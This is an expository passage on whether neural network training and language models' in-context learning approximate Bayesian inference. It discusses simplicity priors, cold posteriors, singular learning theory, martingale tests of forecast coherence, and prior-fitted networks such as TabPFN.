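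A correlation also does not show whether the prior's simplicity makes networks generalise. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this by changing the prior. Their networks learned functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions. They measured a function's complexity by how much a standard compression method shortened its list of 128 outputs. In networks with a certain type of unit, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias towards simple functions.

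The size of the bias matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the ordinary network, the prior probability of each function falls roughly as 2^−K, which cancels this growth, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. In the altered network, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex ones. After training on 64 of the inputs, the altered network did significantly worse than the ordinary one on simple targets, and SGD did not make up the difference. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

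When the researchers changed the prior, generalisation changed too, which is the better evidence that the prior is responsible for it. They saw similar patterns with images, though they could not calculate the likelihoods there. They also expect systems like GPT-4 to depend on biases well beyond a preference for simplicity.

### Short programs or smooth curves?

AI safety researchers debated this work online, and much of the argument was about what "simple" means. One critic objected that most networks take continuous inputs, such as the brightness of a pixel, while the complexity measures apply to lists of discrete outputs. Cutting a continuous space into labelled boxes discards information about which boxes are close together. For example, cutting a bell curve into pieces and scattering them millions of units apart does not change its complexity by a standard measure of information. But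 if being nearly right counts, the scattered pieces are much harder to describe than the curve, because confusing one piece with another is a huge error.

Skalse replied that the discrete measures are only proxies, that different complexity measures usually rank objects similarly, and that estimating probabilities by sampling requires discrete categories. The critic answered that the rankings agree only if the translation from continuous to discrete preserves the relevant structure, and nobody had shown that it does. The objection seems right about the theory, but it is weaker against the comparison between SGD and the posterior, which uses discrete categories only to count functions and doesn't depend on a complexity measure.

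Another critic argued that networks favour smooth functions rather than short programs. A preference for smooth functions helps a learner interpolate, or fill the gaps between known examples. A preference for short programs would also help it continue a pattern far beyond those examples.

Skalse agreed that some functions with short programs have small volumes, and gave the example of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has about the shortest program possible. Suppose a plain feed-forward network is trained to output the same binary number it receives, but is trained only on odd numbers. The last binary digit of an odd number is always 1, so the network can fit every example by always outputting 1 in that position. Given 4 (100 in binary), it may well output 5 (101). A program can state the rule "copy every digit" once, but this kind of network has separate weights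 for each output and no compact way to represent the general rule.

As Skalse pointed out, the identity function is also very smooth, so smoothness doesn't fully describe the bias either. What counts as simple depends on the architecture, as Musat (2026) shows in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. Musat studies looped networks, which can reuse a procedure because they apply the same layers repeatedly. If the weights have fixed precision, the smallest total size of weights that can compute a function f approaches K(f) / log₂ K(f), in suitable units, as f's Kolmogorov complexity K(f) grows. The logarithm appears because a non-zero weight carries information through its position as well as its value.

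This theorem connects short programs to the penalty on large weights that engineers routinely use in training. But it applies to the best possible solution, which SGD may never find. According to Musat's preliminary analysis, the full posterior under an ordinary prior over weights probably does not resemble the one used in Solomonoff induction.

### How much does gradient descent add?

One reader of the 2021 results complained that they included no statistical measure of fit and that many points lay far from perfect agreement. But a tenfold discrepancy is small when probabilities range over dozens of powers of ten, and after a rough calculation from the plots, the same reader accepted that most of the bias comes from the prior.

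Batch size can still matter in practice. When Mingard and colleagues increased it from 32 to 512 examples in one setting, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67%. They also tested whether longer training would make SGD's own biases more apparent. They continued for 64 passes through the data after a perfect fit, and the correlation stayed similar. That is reassuring for small networks, but modern training runs use far more computation.

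There is a theoretical reason to expect training to bear some resemblance to Bayesian inference. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the standard argument. Small batches make each step of SGD slightly random. If the steps are small and this noise varies slowly across weight space, the weights move like a particle jostled by heat, and in the long run the time they spend in each region follows a sharpened or flattened version of the posterior. However, training may be far too short to reach this long-run behavior. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), training real networks probably does not sample from the posterior. Even an algorithm designed to do so, by adding the right amount of noise at each step, would need an unrealistic amount of time.

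Direct tests of random sampling have also disagreed. In one set of experiments, networks with randomly drawn weights that happened to fit the training data generalised poorly. Another set estimated volumes using methods from molecular physics and supported the idea that good solutions take up more space. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the experiments had used training sets of different sizes, and tested sizes in between on networks whose weights take only two values. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This fits the 2021 results, where the agreement became tighter as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. So the prior probably explains most of generalisation when data are plentiful, with SGD contributing more when they are scarce.

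### Networks that are Bayesian on purpose

Some researchers build explicitly Bayesian neural networks by sampling many weight settings from the posterior and averaging the resulting predictions. If ordinary networks work because they approximate Bayesian inference, one might expect closer approximations to work at least as well.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found the opposite. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1, and a lower temperature makes the posterior sharper, as if the learner had seen every example several times. Setting T = 1/2 would square the prior odds of "tough" against "fragile" and make a cup's survival multiply them by 81 instead of nine.

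On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the true posterior predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. Lowering the posterior's temperature below 1/10 improved the predictions significantly, and this benefit, called the cold-posterior effect, persisted down to 1/10,000. For film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly 0.01 to 0.2.

The posterior average did worse than SGD's networks, which is awkward for the Bayesian account. By the usual measure of error for probability forecasts, the average of several forecasts never has a larger error than the individual forecasts have on average. If SGD's networks were typical draws from this posterior, the posterior average should have at least matched them. This conflicts less with the 2021 results than it seems to, because Mingard and colleagues counted only networks that fit the training set perfectly, which they describe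 as similar to a low-temperature version of the cross-entropy objective.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, suspected that something else in Wenzel and colleagues' set-up was responsible. They used full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior and uses the whole training set at every step. This method samples the true posterior if it runs long enough. They ran it on 512 specialised processors, and the CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as more than 60 million passes of ordinary training. At T = 1, the samples' averaged predictions beat SGD and deep ensembles on photographs and film reviews.

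They attributed the cold-posterior effect largely to data augmentation, in which engineers add altered copies of each image, such as mirror images. The likelihood doesn't properly account for the extra evidence from these copies, and a lower temperature can partly compensate. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared.

But the Bayesian networks did surprisingly badly on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. On severe corruptions, even a single SGD network did better, and lowering the temperature helped the Bayesian networks. This matters for safety because engineers often use Bayesian methods to handle unfamiliar inputs. It's also uncertain how close the samples came to the true posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed them and found that independent runs differed in accuracy by up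 to 8% on some corruptions, which suggests the runs explored different parts of the posterior.

The cold posterior effect has causes other than data augmentation. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it with augmentation alone, with an altered prior alone, and with curation alone (selecting examples that are unusually easy to label). *Priors Matter* (2025) found that colder posteriors also helped agents learning simplified Atari games. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), misspecification produces the effect only when the posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the training data too loosely. The paper also shows that a cooled posterior is an exact Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood.

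Cooling can also correct for a crude approximation. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) finds that, with a suitable temperature, a common approximate method can match the exact Bayesian forecast. Overall, this later work suggests that cold posteriors are evidence against particular priors, likelihoods and approximations more than against Bayesian inference itself. But if a designer can choose a different prior whenever the Bayesian account fails, calling training "Bayesian" predicts very little until someone specifies the prior.

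### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how a Bayesian learner behaves when many weight settings compute the same function. It measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the allowed error gets smaller. If the error grows as w² around the best value of a weight w, making the allowed error 100 times smaller shrinks the acceptable range of w by a factor of 10. If it grows as w⁴, the range shrinks by a factor of about 3. In general, the volume with error below ε scales roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. With n examples, the posterior favours regions with a low value of n × (training error) + λ × log n. A region with higher error can therefore be favoured if its λ is low enough, and the best region can change abruptly as n grows. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, extend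 the theory to SGD by modelling late training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior (one with an altered temperature), limited by which regions SGD can reach.

Skalse objected that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalise well, because its version of simplicity depends on how a model's weights map to functions. A simple example of the kind he used is a polynomial with a coefficient written as 5 + w³ instead of w. Many more values of w then give a coefficient close to 5 than one close to 0, so the curve with the larger coefficient would be simpler by the theory's measure. A proponent replied that networks do obey Occam's razor in the theory's own sense, but accepted that introductory articles had led readers to think the theory had solved the puzzle of generalisation. The proponent saw its main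 value in explaining sudden changes during training and the structures that emerge, and Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful for studying training.

### Does a bias towards simplicity justify anything?

A prior that favours simple functions helps only if the functions to be learned are simple. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by letting an algorithm redesign the units of a network for each task. The new units were barely better than standard ones at sorting images into classes, but when the network had to output the class number as a quantity, units that favoured more complex functions did clearly better on the same images. They also helped with tables of data, where a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly.

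Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that many explanations of deep learning make this assumption without stating it when they appeal to "simplicity". Classical learning theory does have theorems that give better guarantees for simplicity, but they concern the whole set of functions that a learner can choose from. In one version, if a learner picks a function that fits m examples perfectly from a set of N functions, then with 95% confidence the function's error on new examples from the same source is at most (ln N + 3) / m. With a million functions and 1,000 examples, this bound is about 1.7%. A network that can label 10,000 training images in every possible way has at least 2^10,000 functions to choose from, which raises the bound to at least 69%, worse than guessing between two classes.

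According to the newer explanations, training picks a simple function from this enormous set. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to its accuracy on new data. In their view, the familiar name makes a substantial assumption about the world look like an accepted principle.

A theorem that Mingard and colleagues use partly fills the gap. If a learner samples from its posterior, its error is roughly at most −ln P(S) / m, where P(S) is the prior probability of fitting all m training examples. For 10,000 images, even a one in 10^87 chance that a random network fits them would limit the error to about 2%. The theorem holds for any prior chosen before seeing the data, whether or not it favours simple functions. A bias towards simplicity therefore gives a useful bound only if it makes the observed labels relatively probable. The bound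 applies to SGD only to the extent that SGD samples from the posterior.

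## Do language models make Bayesian predictions from their prompts?

A language model's weights are fixed after training, but its predictions still improve as it reads examples in a prompt. This is called in-context learning. For example, given "sea → mer, bread → pain, dog →", a model will probably continue with "chien", although the prompt never mentions French. Whether in-context learning is Bayesian is a separate question from whether SGD samples from a posterior over weights, because a network could be a typical draw from that posterior and still make poor use of its prompt.

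Xie and colleagues proposed the best-known Bayesian account in 2021. They suggested that each document has a hidden "concept", such as a topic or a format, which persists from one sentence to the next. To predict the document well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. The examples in a prompt make one concept much more probable than the rest, and the model continues the text to fit it. Other researchers explain in-context learning by its mechanism, either as parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it, or as layers that do something like gradient descent on the examples. These explanations don't necessarily conflict with the Bayesian one, which describes a network's predictions rather than how it computes them.

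### Why the posterior predictive has the lowest loss

A language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy loss, which is −log₂ q bits if the model gave the actual next token a probability of q. The loss is therefore one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8.

Suppose each training sequence is made in two steps, by drawing a hidden task θ from a prior P(θ) and then generating tokens from that task. Let c be the tokens so far, and let p(y | c) be how often token y comes next among all the sequences that begin with c. The network can't tell these sequences apart, so it has to make the same forecast, q(y | c), for all of them. Its average loss is

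−Σ p(y | c) log₂ q(y | c) = H(p) + KL(p‖q), summed over every y.

H(p) is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect forecaster. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂ (p/q), which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when q(y | c) = p(y | c). By the rules of probability, p(y | c) is the posterior predictive, with the hidden tasks in place of the hypotheses about cups.

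In the example of the cups, 36% of the sequences that begin with one survival continue with a break. A network that forecasts a break with probability 0.36 has an average loss of just under 0.95 bits. The average loss is 1 bit for a forecast of 0.5, and about 1.3 bits for a forecast of 0.1, which would be right if the cups were certainly tough. Any forecast other than 0.36 has a higher average loss, so training pushes the network towards 0.36, which is the Bayesian forecast.

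The best forecast for any data is the true conditional probability, so the result describes inference only if hidden tasks generated the data. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) give a version of the proof in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* and point out that it doesn't show whether any particular network can represent or learn the best forecast. The result also doesn't cover contexts that never occur in training. The loss is an average over contexts that do occur, so the network can forecast anything in other contexts without increasing the loss.

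Most language models in use have also had further training, often with rewards for good answers and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that the best trade-off between the two is to multiply each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescale the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.5, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 7.4. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, but a reward isn't evidence that an answer is true. If raters like confident answers, the new probabilities may be worse forecasts than the original ones.

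### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true posterior for ordinary text, so Agarwal and colleagues built artificial tasks for which they could calculate it exactly. They trained small networks, most with two to five million weights, and compared the entropy of each prediction with that of the exact Bayesian prediction.

One task uses a secret code that pairs each of 20 symbols with one of the same 20, never using a partner twice. The network sees some of the pairs and has to predict the partner of a new symbol. Every unused partner is equally likely, so after n pairs the uncertainty is log₂(20 − n) bits. It falls from 4.32 bits at the start to 3.32 bits after ten pairs. The first pair removes 0.07 bits, while the nineteenth removes one bit because it reduces the possibilities from two to one. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so the network can't succeed by memorising them.

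Another task uses a hidden Markov model with five hidden states and five symbols. The process moves at random between the states and emits a symbol that depends on its current state. At each step, an exact Bayesian predictor works out how likely the process is to have moved to each state, then applies Bayes' rule to the symbol that appeared. The third task, recall, is closer to a memory test, in which the network reads a list of pairs and then has to give the partner of one item.

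Agarwal and colleagues compared four kinds of network. The transformer, the design behind most language models, has attention layers that can use information from any earlier token. An LSTM is an older design that processes one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Mamba also carries forward a summary, but each input has more effect on what the summary keeps. The MLP is a plain feed-forward network that receives the whole sequence at once. The table gives the average error in entropy for the first two tasks and the accuracy for the third.

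| Network | Secret code (error in bits) | Hidden states (error in bits) | Recall (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | not given |

All four networks had the same kind of objective, so the differences in their results show how much depends on architecture. The LSTM succeeds at the code task because it only has to store which symbols have been used, but it fails when the hidden state keeps changing. Different forecasts can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the transformer's full forecasts with the exact ones. On new symbols in the code task, the divergence was about 0.001 bits. In a fourth task, fitting a line to noisy data, it was about 0.05 bits for the transformer and 0.3 for the MLP.

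A separate transformer, tuned for the hidden-state task, had an error of 0.000075 bits on sequences as long as those in its training. At two and a half times that length, its error was still small, at 0.029 bits. A version trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits on the longer sequences, where the maximum possible entropy is 2.32 bits. Testing only at the training length would have made this version look nearly perfect.

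These results are good evidence that a transformer can learn to make nearly exact Bayesian forecasts, but both main tasks are narrow. In the code task, a network can get the right answer by ruling out symbols already used, without representing a probability for any complete code. In the hidden-state task, the input begins with the process's transition and emission probabilities, so the network only has to apply a model, without having to discover it. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to tasks of this kind and leave open whether large language models work the same way.

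### Belief states in the activations

A network's forecasts could match a Bayesian predictor's without anything inside it corresponding to a posterior. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues looked for a posterior inside a transformer they had trained on the output of a three-state hidden Markov model. An ideal observer's belief state consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that sum to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point. For the process the researchers chose, the reachable points form a fractal.

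The researchers recorded the activations in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They fitted a linear map from those numbers to the exact belief states. The map reproduced the fractal closely, and the fit was better in networks with lower loss. This is striking because the network was trained only to predict the next symbol and never saw the hidden states or the triangle.

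Researchers can't use this method to discover what an unfamiliar model represents, because they need to know the correct beliefs in advance to fit the map. The method also can't show whether a network uses the information it contains. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. The researchers gave the model strings of zeros and ones and could read the running count from its activations almost perfectly. They then inserted the relevant part of the activations from one prompt into the model's processing of another prompt with a different count. This moved the forecast between 85% and 88% of the way to the first prompt's forecast, while inserting random directions had almost no effect. So the model does use the count, which is all that a Bayesian predictor needs from a series of coin flips.

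### A few training tasks or many

If training pushes a network towards the posterior predictive, the prior should be the distribution of tasks in its training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this with a task in which eight hidden coefficients turn eight inputs into an output, with some noise. A transformer saw up to 16 examples and had to predict the output for each new set of inputs. The researchers drew a fixed number of coefficient lists from a bell curve and trained the transformer only on those, with new inputs and noise each time.

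A Bayesian predictor that uses the training lists as its prior gives each list a weight proportional to exp(−E / 2σ²), where E is the list's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. If E is 1 for one list and 3 for another, the first gets about 55 times as much weight. This predictor does as well as possible on the training tasks, but it can only blend the lists it already has. A predictor with the whole bell curve as its prior can adapt to any list. It makes the same forecasts as ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while pulling the coefficients towards zero.

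With up to about 64 training lists, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor and did poorly on new lists. With more lists, it moved towards ridge regression, and with tens of thousands it did about as well as ridge regression on new lists. The effect of training longer on the same lists depended on whether their number was above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Below the threshold, extra training made the transformer more like the memorising predictor. Above it, extra training made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor would have had a lower training loss.

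To test whether insufficient training explained the result, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network four times as long, and its threshold did not change. They also tried blurring each memorised list, in case the network was remembering the lists imprecisely, but it still did better on new lists than the best blurred version. However, no finite experiment can rule out that the network would eventually memorise the lists.

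This is strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the prior. It could still be Bayesian inference with a different prior, because ridge regression is also a posterior predictive. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft and colleagues give the memorising strategy a prior over the tasks seen in training and the generalising strategy a prior over the wider distribution they came from. They explain the choice between the two as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, since the ridge formula is simpler than storing 30,000 lists. This trade-off resembles the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues found in image classifiers.

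The researchers fixed the wider prior in advance, so it wasn't chosen to fit the results. When they drew the lists from a more sharply peaked distribution, the network approached the best predictor for that distribution instead. The remaining interpretation therefore makes real predictions, but they don't follow from the training loss alone. To know which prior a network will end up with, a designer also has to know what its architecture and training make easy to learn.

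Memorising tasks also lets a predictor perform well on shorter sequences. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares ideal predictors on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. With 128 possible tasks, a predictor that has memorised them all approaches its best performance after about 100 symbols, while one that has to learn the pattern from scratch needs about 10,000 to perform comparably.

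Comparing forecasts can be misleading, because different posteriors sometimes give the same forecast. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recover a network's posterior by having it continue its own input. They give it 32 coin flips, five of them heads, let it generate many more, and record the overall share of heads. Repeating this gives a distribution of shares. For a network trained on coins with every possible bias, this distribution closely matched the exact posterior. Starting from an empty prompt recovers the network's prior in the same way.

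Aswadi and colleagues found the same shift from memorising to generalising as the number of training tasks increased. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks generalised early in training and then specialised in the tasks they had seen. In regression with eight training tasks, prompts from those tasks produced the memorising posterior, but prompts from new tasks matched neither reference posterior. The researchers can't tell whether the network had really departed from both or whether their method fails on such prompts. They also don't know whether the method would work on language models.

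A single network can also use both strategies. In Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, each training task corresponds to a direction in the activations. On a familiar task, the activations are a mixture of these directions, weighted roughly by the tasks' posterior probabilities. On a new task, the network uses activations nearly at right angles to all of them. Yan and colleagues found related patterns in 12 pretrained language models, but their account fails for a small artificial language of nested brackets, where the earlier part of a sequence has no compact summary. Ordinary text also has nested structure, which may limit how well the account applies to it.

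### The martingale test

Each of these experiments compares a network with one or two priors. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduced a test that could rule out every prior at once, at least for data whose order carries no information.

Their example is a drug trial with 100 patients, half of whom take a new headache medicine and half ibuprofen. After 50 results, the company has a language model generate the other 50 many times and uses the average outcome to decide whether to continue the trial. The order of the patients doesn't matter, so the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same results has the same probability. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, a predictor treats an unlimited sequence as exchangeable only if its forecasts are those of a Bayesian with some prior over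 a hidden quantity, such as the drug's success rate.

Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which is easier to test. Given the same data, the forecast for the next observation has to equal the forecast for any later one:

P(next = z | data) = P(k-th from now = z | data), for every k.

The model generates the observations in between to obtain the forecast on the right, and the tester averages that forecast over many runs. The Bayesian robot passes this test. After one cup has survived, its forecast that the next will break is 0.36. If it imagines a break, its forecast for the cup after that rises to 0.58, and if it imagines a survival, the forecast falls to 0.24. The average, 0.36 × 0.58 + 0.64 × 0.24, is again 0.36. Imagined cups provide no evidence, so on average they shouldn't change the forecast. If a model's forecast drifts, the company's decision could depend on how many patients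 the model generates.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. For coin flips, they gave the models 50 results and had them generate more. Most models passed when they generated 25 more flips, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues suggest that extra training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3.

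Another test was whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the proper rate as the prompt got longer. It shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had only a few examples.

Long runs are a severe test for any approximate predictor. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on fairly short runs and looked for large failures. The test also assumes that a good predictor would treat the data as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. But a Bayesian predictor of text might allow for the chance that a person made up the coin flips, or that the pattern will change halfway through, so its forecasts could drift without any error in its reasoning. This weakens the conclusion that the models aren't Bayesian in any sense. The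 drift would still be a problem for the drug company, because order is guaranteed to be irrelevant in its trial.

### What order effects cost

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models aren't exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data. They reply that the size of the failure matters and can be measured in the same units as the training loss. If the data come from the Bayesian reference, a model's extra loss per prediction is the divergence KL(p‖q) between the Bayesian forecast p and the model's forecast q.

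They split this extra loss into two parts. The first comes from showing the prompt's examples in a single arbitrary order. Different orders may give different forecasts, and when they do, averaging the forecasts over many orders lowers the expected loss, just as averaging several networks does. The size of that reduction is the first part. The second part would remain even if order had no effect.

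With 256 examples in the prompt, the total extra loss for Qwen2.5 models was 0.011 to 0.020 bits per prediction on coin flips, and 0.022 to 0.039 bits with four possible symbols. These figures include every departure from the Bayesian forecast, not just order effects. They come from a forecast into which the researchers mixed 1% of a uniform guess to avoid probabilities near zero.

That gap is small, but 256 examples make the test easy, because a Bayesian forecast is by then almost the same as the observed frequency of each symbol, and a model that simply counted would do nearly as well. Short prompts distinguish the two better. After four examples with four possible symbols, some symbols have usually not appeared yet, and pure counting gives them a probability of zero. The models gave them some probability, as a Bayesian would, and were much closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the counts.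 However, they still diverged from the Bayesian forecast by 0.12 to 0.13 bits, even after averaging over orders. They also did worse at continuing numerical data that followed a straight line or a plane, where the 7B model's extra loss was between 0.13 and 0.67 bits with 25 to 100 examples.

Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to positional encoding, the signal that tells a transformer where each token is. Small transformers trained on coin flips without this signal gave the same forecast for every order of the flips, to within rounding error. Resetting the positions in Qwen2.5-7B made its forecasts vary about 21 times less with order on a task where the order of the examples didn't matter. But order often matters, so removing positional information isn't a general solution. In a task that depended on which example came first, resetting the positions raised the loss from 0.18 to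 0.95 bits.

The effect of order on the loss varied across practical tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the examples barely changed the loss. When the models answered questions from a set of retrieved passages, averaging over orders reduced the loss by about 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The two sets of results are compatible. An extra loss of 0.02 bits per step adds up to 2 bits over 100 steps. A typical sequence from the Bayesian predictor would then be about four times as probable under that predictor as under the model, so the model's output could drift considerably. Someone who wants one forecast from real data can probably tolerate the error. The drug company has more reason to worry, because it feeds the model's output back into it dozens of times. Chlon and colleagues did not show that long generated runs avoid drift,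 and Falck and colleagues did not measure how much the failures they found affect ordinary prediction.

### Repeated answers from newer models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test in a setting closer to ordinary use. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with each model's earlier answers kept in its context. Because each question had only a few possible answers, they could read the exact probability of each one from the model instead of estimating it from samples.

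The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This drift is milder than the failures on long runs of coin flips, but a stable average is necessary, not sufficient, for the martingale property. Llama could also settle on a bad forecast. On a set of common-sense questions, the settled forecast was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked each question once in the usual way. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given independently reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%.

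Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models so that their early forecasts matched their later ones, which reduced the drift much further. But a coherent model may still be poorly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, and likewise for other confidence levels. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain every day in a desert passes the martingale test but is badly calibrated. On the common-sense questions, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy was 0.11 when the researchers asked it directly. The gap rose to 0.20 with the five starting answers alone, and fell to 0.07 when the researchers combined them with fine-tuning.

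Both models are small and much less capable than the leading systems of late 2026, for which no comparable results seem to be public. Those systems may well make better forecasts, but they have also had much more reward-based training, which the cross-entropy argument doesn't cover, so their skill at mathematics or programming is weak evidence about whether their probabilities are coherent.

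## Can a network be trained to carry out general inference?

The prior inside a language model is hard to identify because it depends on the training text, the architecture and the training process. A designer can avoid part of this problem by writing the prior as a program that generates artificial data, then training a network on that data. The posterior predictive gives the lowest cross-entropy loss, so a well-trained network should approximate Bayesian forecasts under the designer's prior.

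*The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) describes the method. In each round, a program draws a new hidden process from the prior, generates a dataset from it, hides some of the answers and trains the network to predict them from the rest. For the kitchen robot, the program would pick fragile, middling or tough cups with the robot's prior probabilities, simulate some falls and hide the last result. After training on enough of these simulations, the network should predict that a cup that has survived one fall will break on the next with probability 0.36, without listing the three hypotheses or their posteriors. Researchers call the trained network a prior-data fitted network. It is a form of amortised inference with an unlimited supply of simulated training data.

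### Artificial tables

The best-developed example is TabPFN, which fills in a missing column of a table, such as whether each patient has a disease. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained it on about 100 million artificial tables and no real ones (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025).

For each table, their program picks a random size and difficulty and draws a random causal graph. To produce a row, it feeds random noise into the points of the graph that have no causes and passes the numbers along the arrows. Each arrow transforms the numbers, using a small random neural network, a random decision tree or a rule that sorts them into categories, and adds more noise. The program then picks some points as visible columns and another as the column to predict. Finally, it makes the table messier, for example by distorting scales, rounding numbers and removing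 entries.

TabPFN reads a whole table at once and outputs probabilities. If the missing column contains numbers, it divides their range into bins and gives each bin a probability, so a forecast can have several peaks. In one demonstration, researchers gave it the positions of 1,000 photons that had passed through two slits, and it reproduced the bands of light that physics predicts.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, rescaling the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. The strongest alternative was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. On classification, TabPFN averaged 0.939 in 2.8 seconds, while CatBoost averaged 0.752 with its default settings and 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning. On numerical predictions, TabPFN's lead over a tuned CatBoost was smaller, at 0.923 to 0.875. Rescaling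 can make small differences in accuracy look large, but TabPFN also matched CatBoost's default accuracy with half the training rows. The researchers expected older methods to remain better on larger tables and on numerical targets that change very abruptly.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the newest version, which accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns. Its most accurate variant, which uses extra computation for each forecast, ranks first on the standard benchmark and beats the best conventional method in 96% of comparisons. The model is weaker on a harder benchmark that includes very large tables and forecasts about later periods or new groups, such as a hospital that was not in the data. Combinations of ordinary networks tuned for each dataset still do better in all three cases. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, though, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them for later periods and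 new groups.

### The assumptions are in the generator

TabPFN's data generator contains many assumptions about how the world produces tables, although TabPFN has no list of what exists. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes several that the company added for an earlier release. Real tables often include latitude and longitude, so the developers added relationships that depend on location. They also added variables that change over time, more realistic categories, and tasks in which the answers lie outside the range of the examples. The previous version handled rapid oscillations badly, so they improved the waves in the generator. For TabPFN-3.5, they added tables in which the rows to predict come from a new group. Results on such tables improved, though the network had also changed.

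This is a little like Cyc, whose staff wrote new axioms whenever they found missing common sense. But the generator's assumptions are much more general than "animals have heads", and they act as a prior that the data in a table can outweigh. The assumptions are also much easier to inspect than a network's weights. For example, Hollmann and colleagues specify that no chain of causes in a graph leads back to its start, so the 2025 version never trained on a system with a feedback loop, such as a room with a thermostat. A reader can then test it on one.

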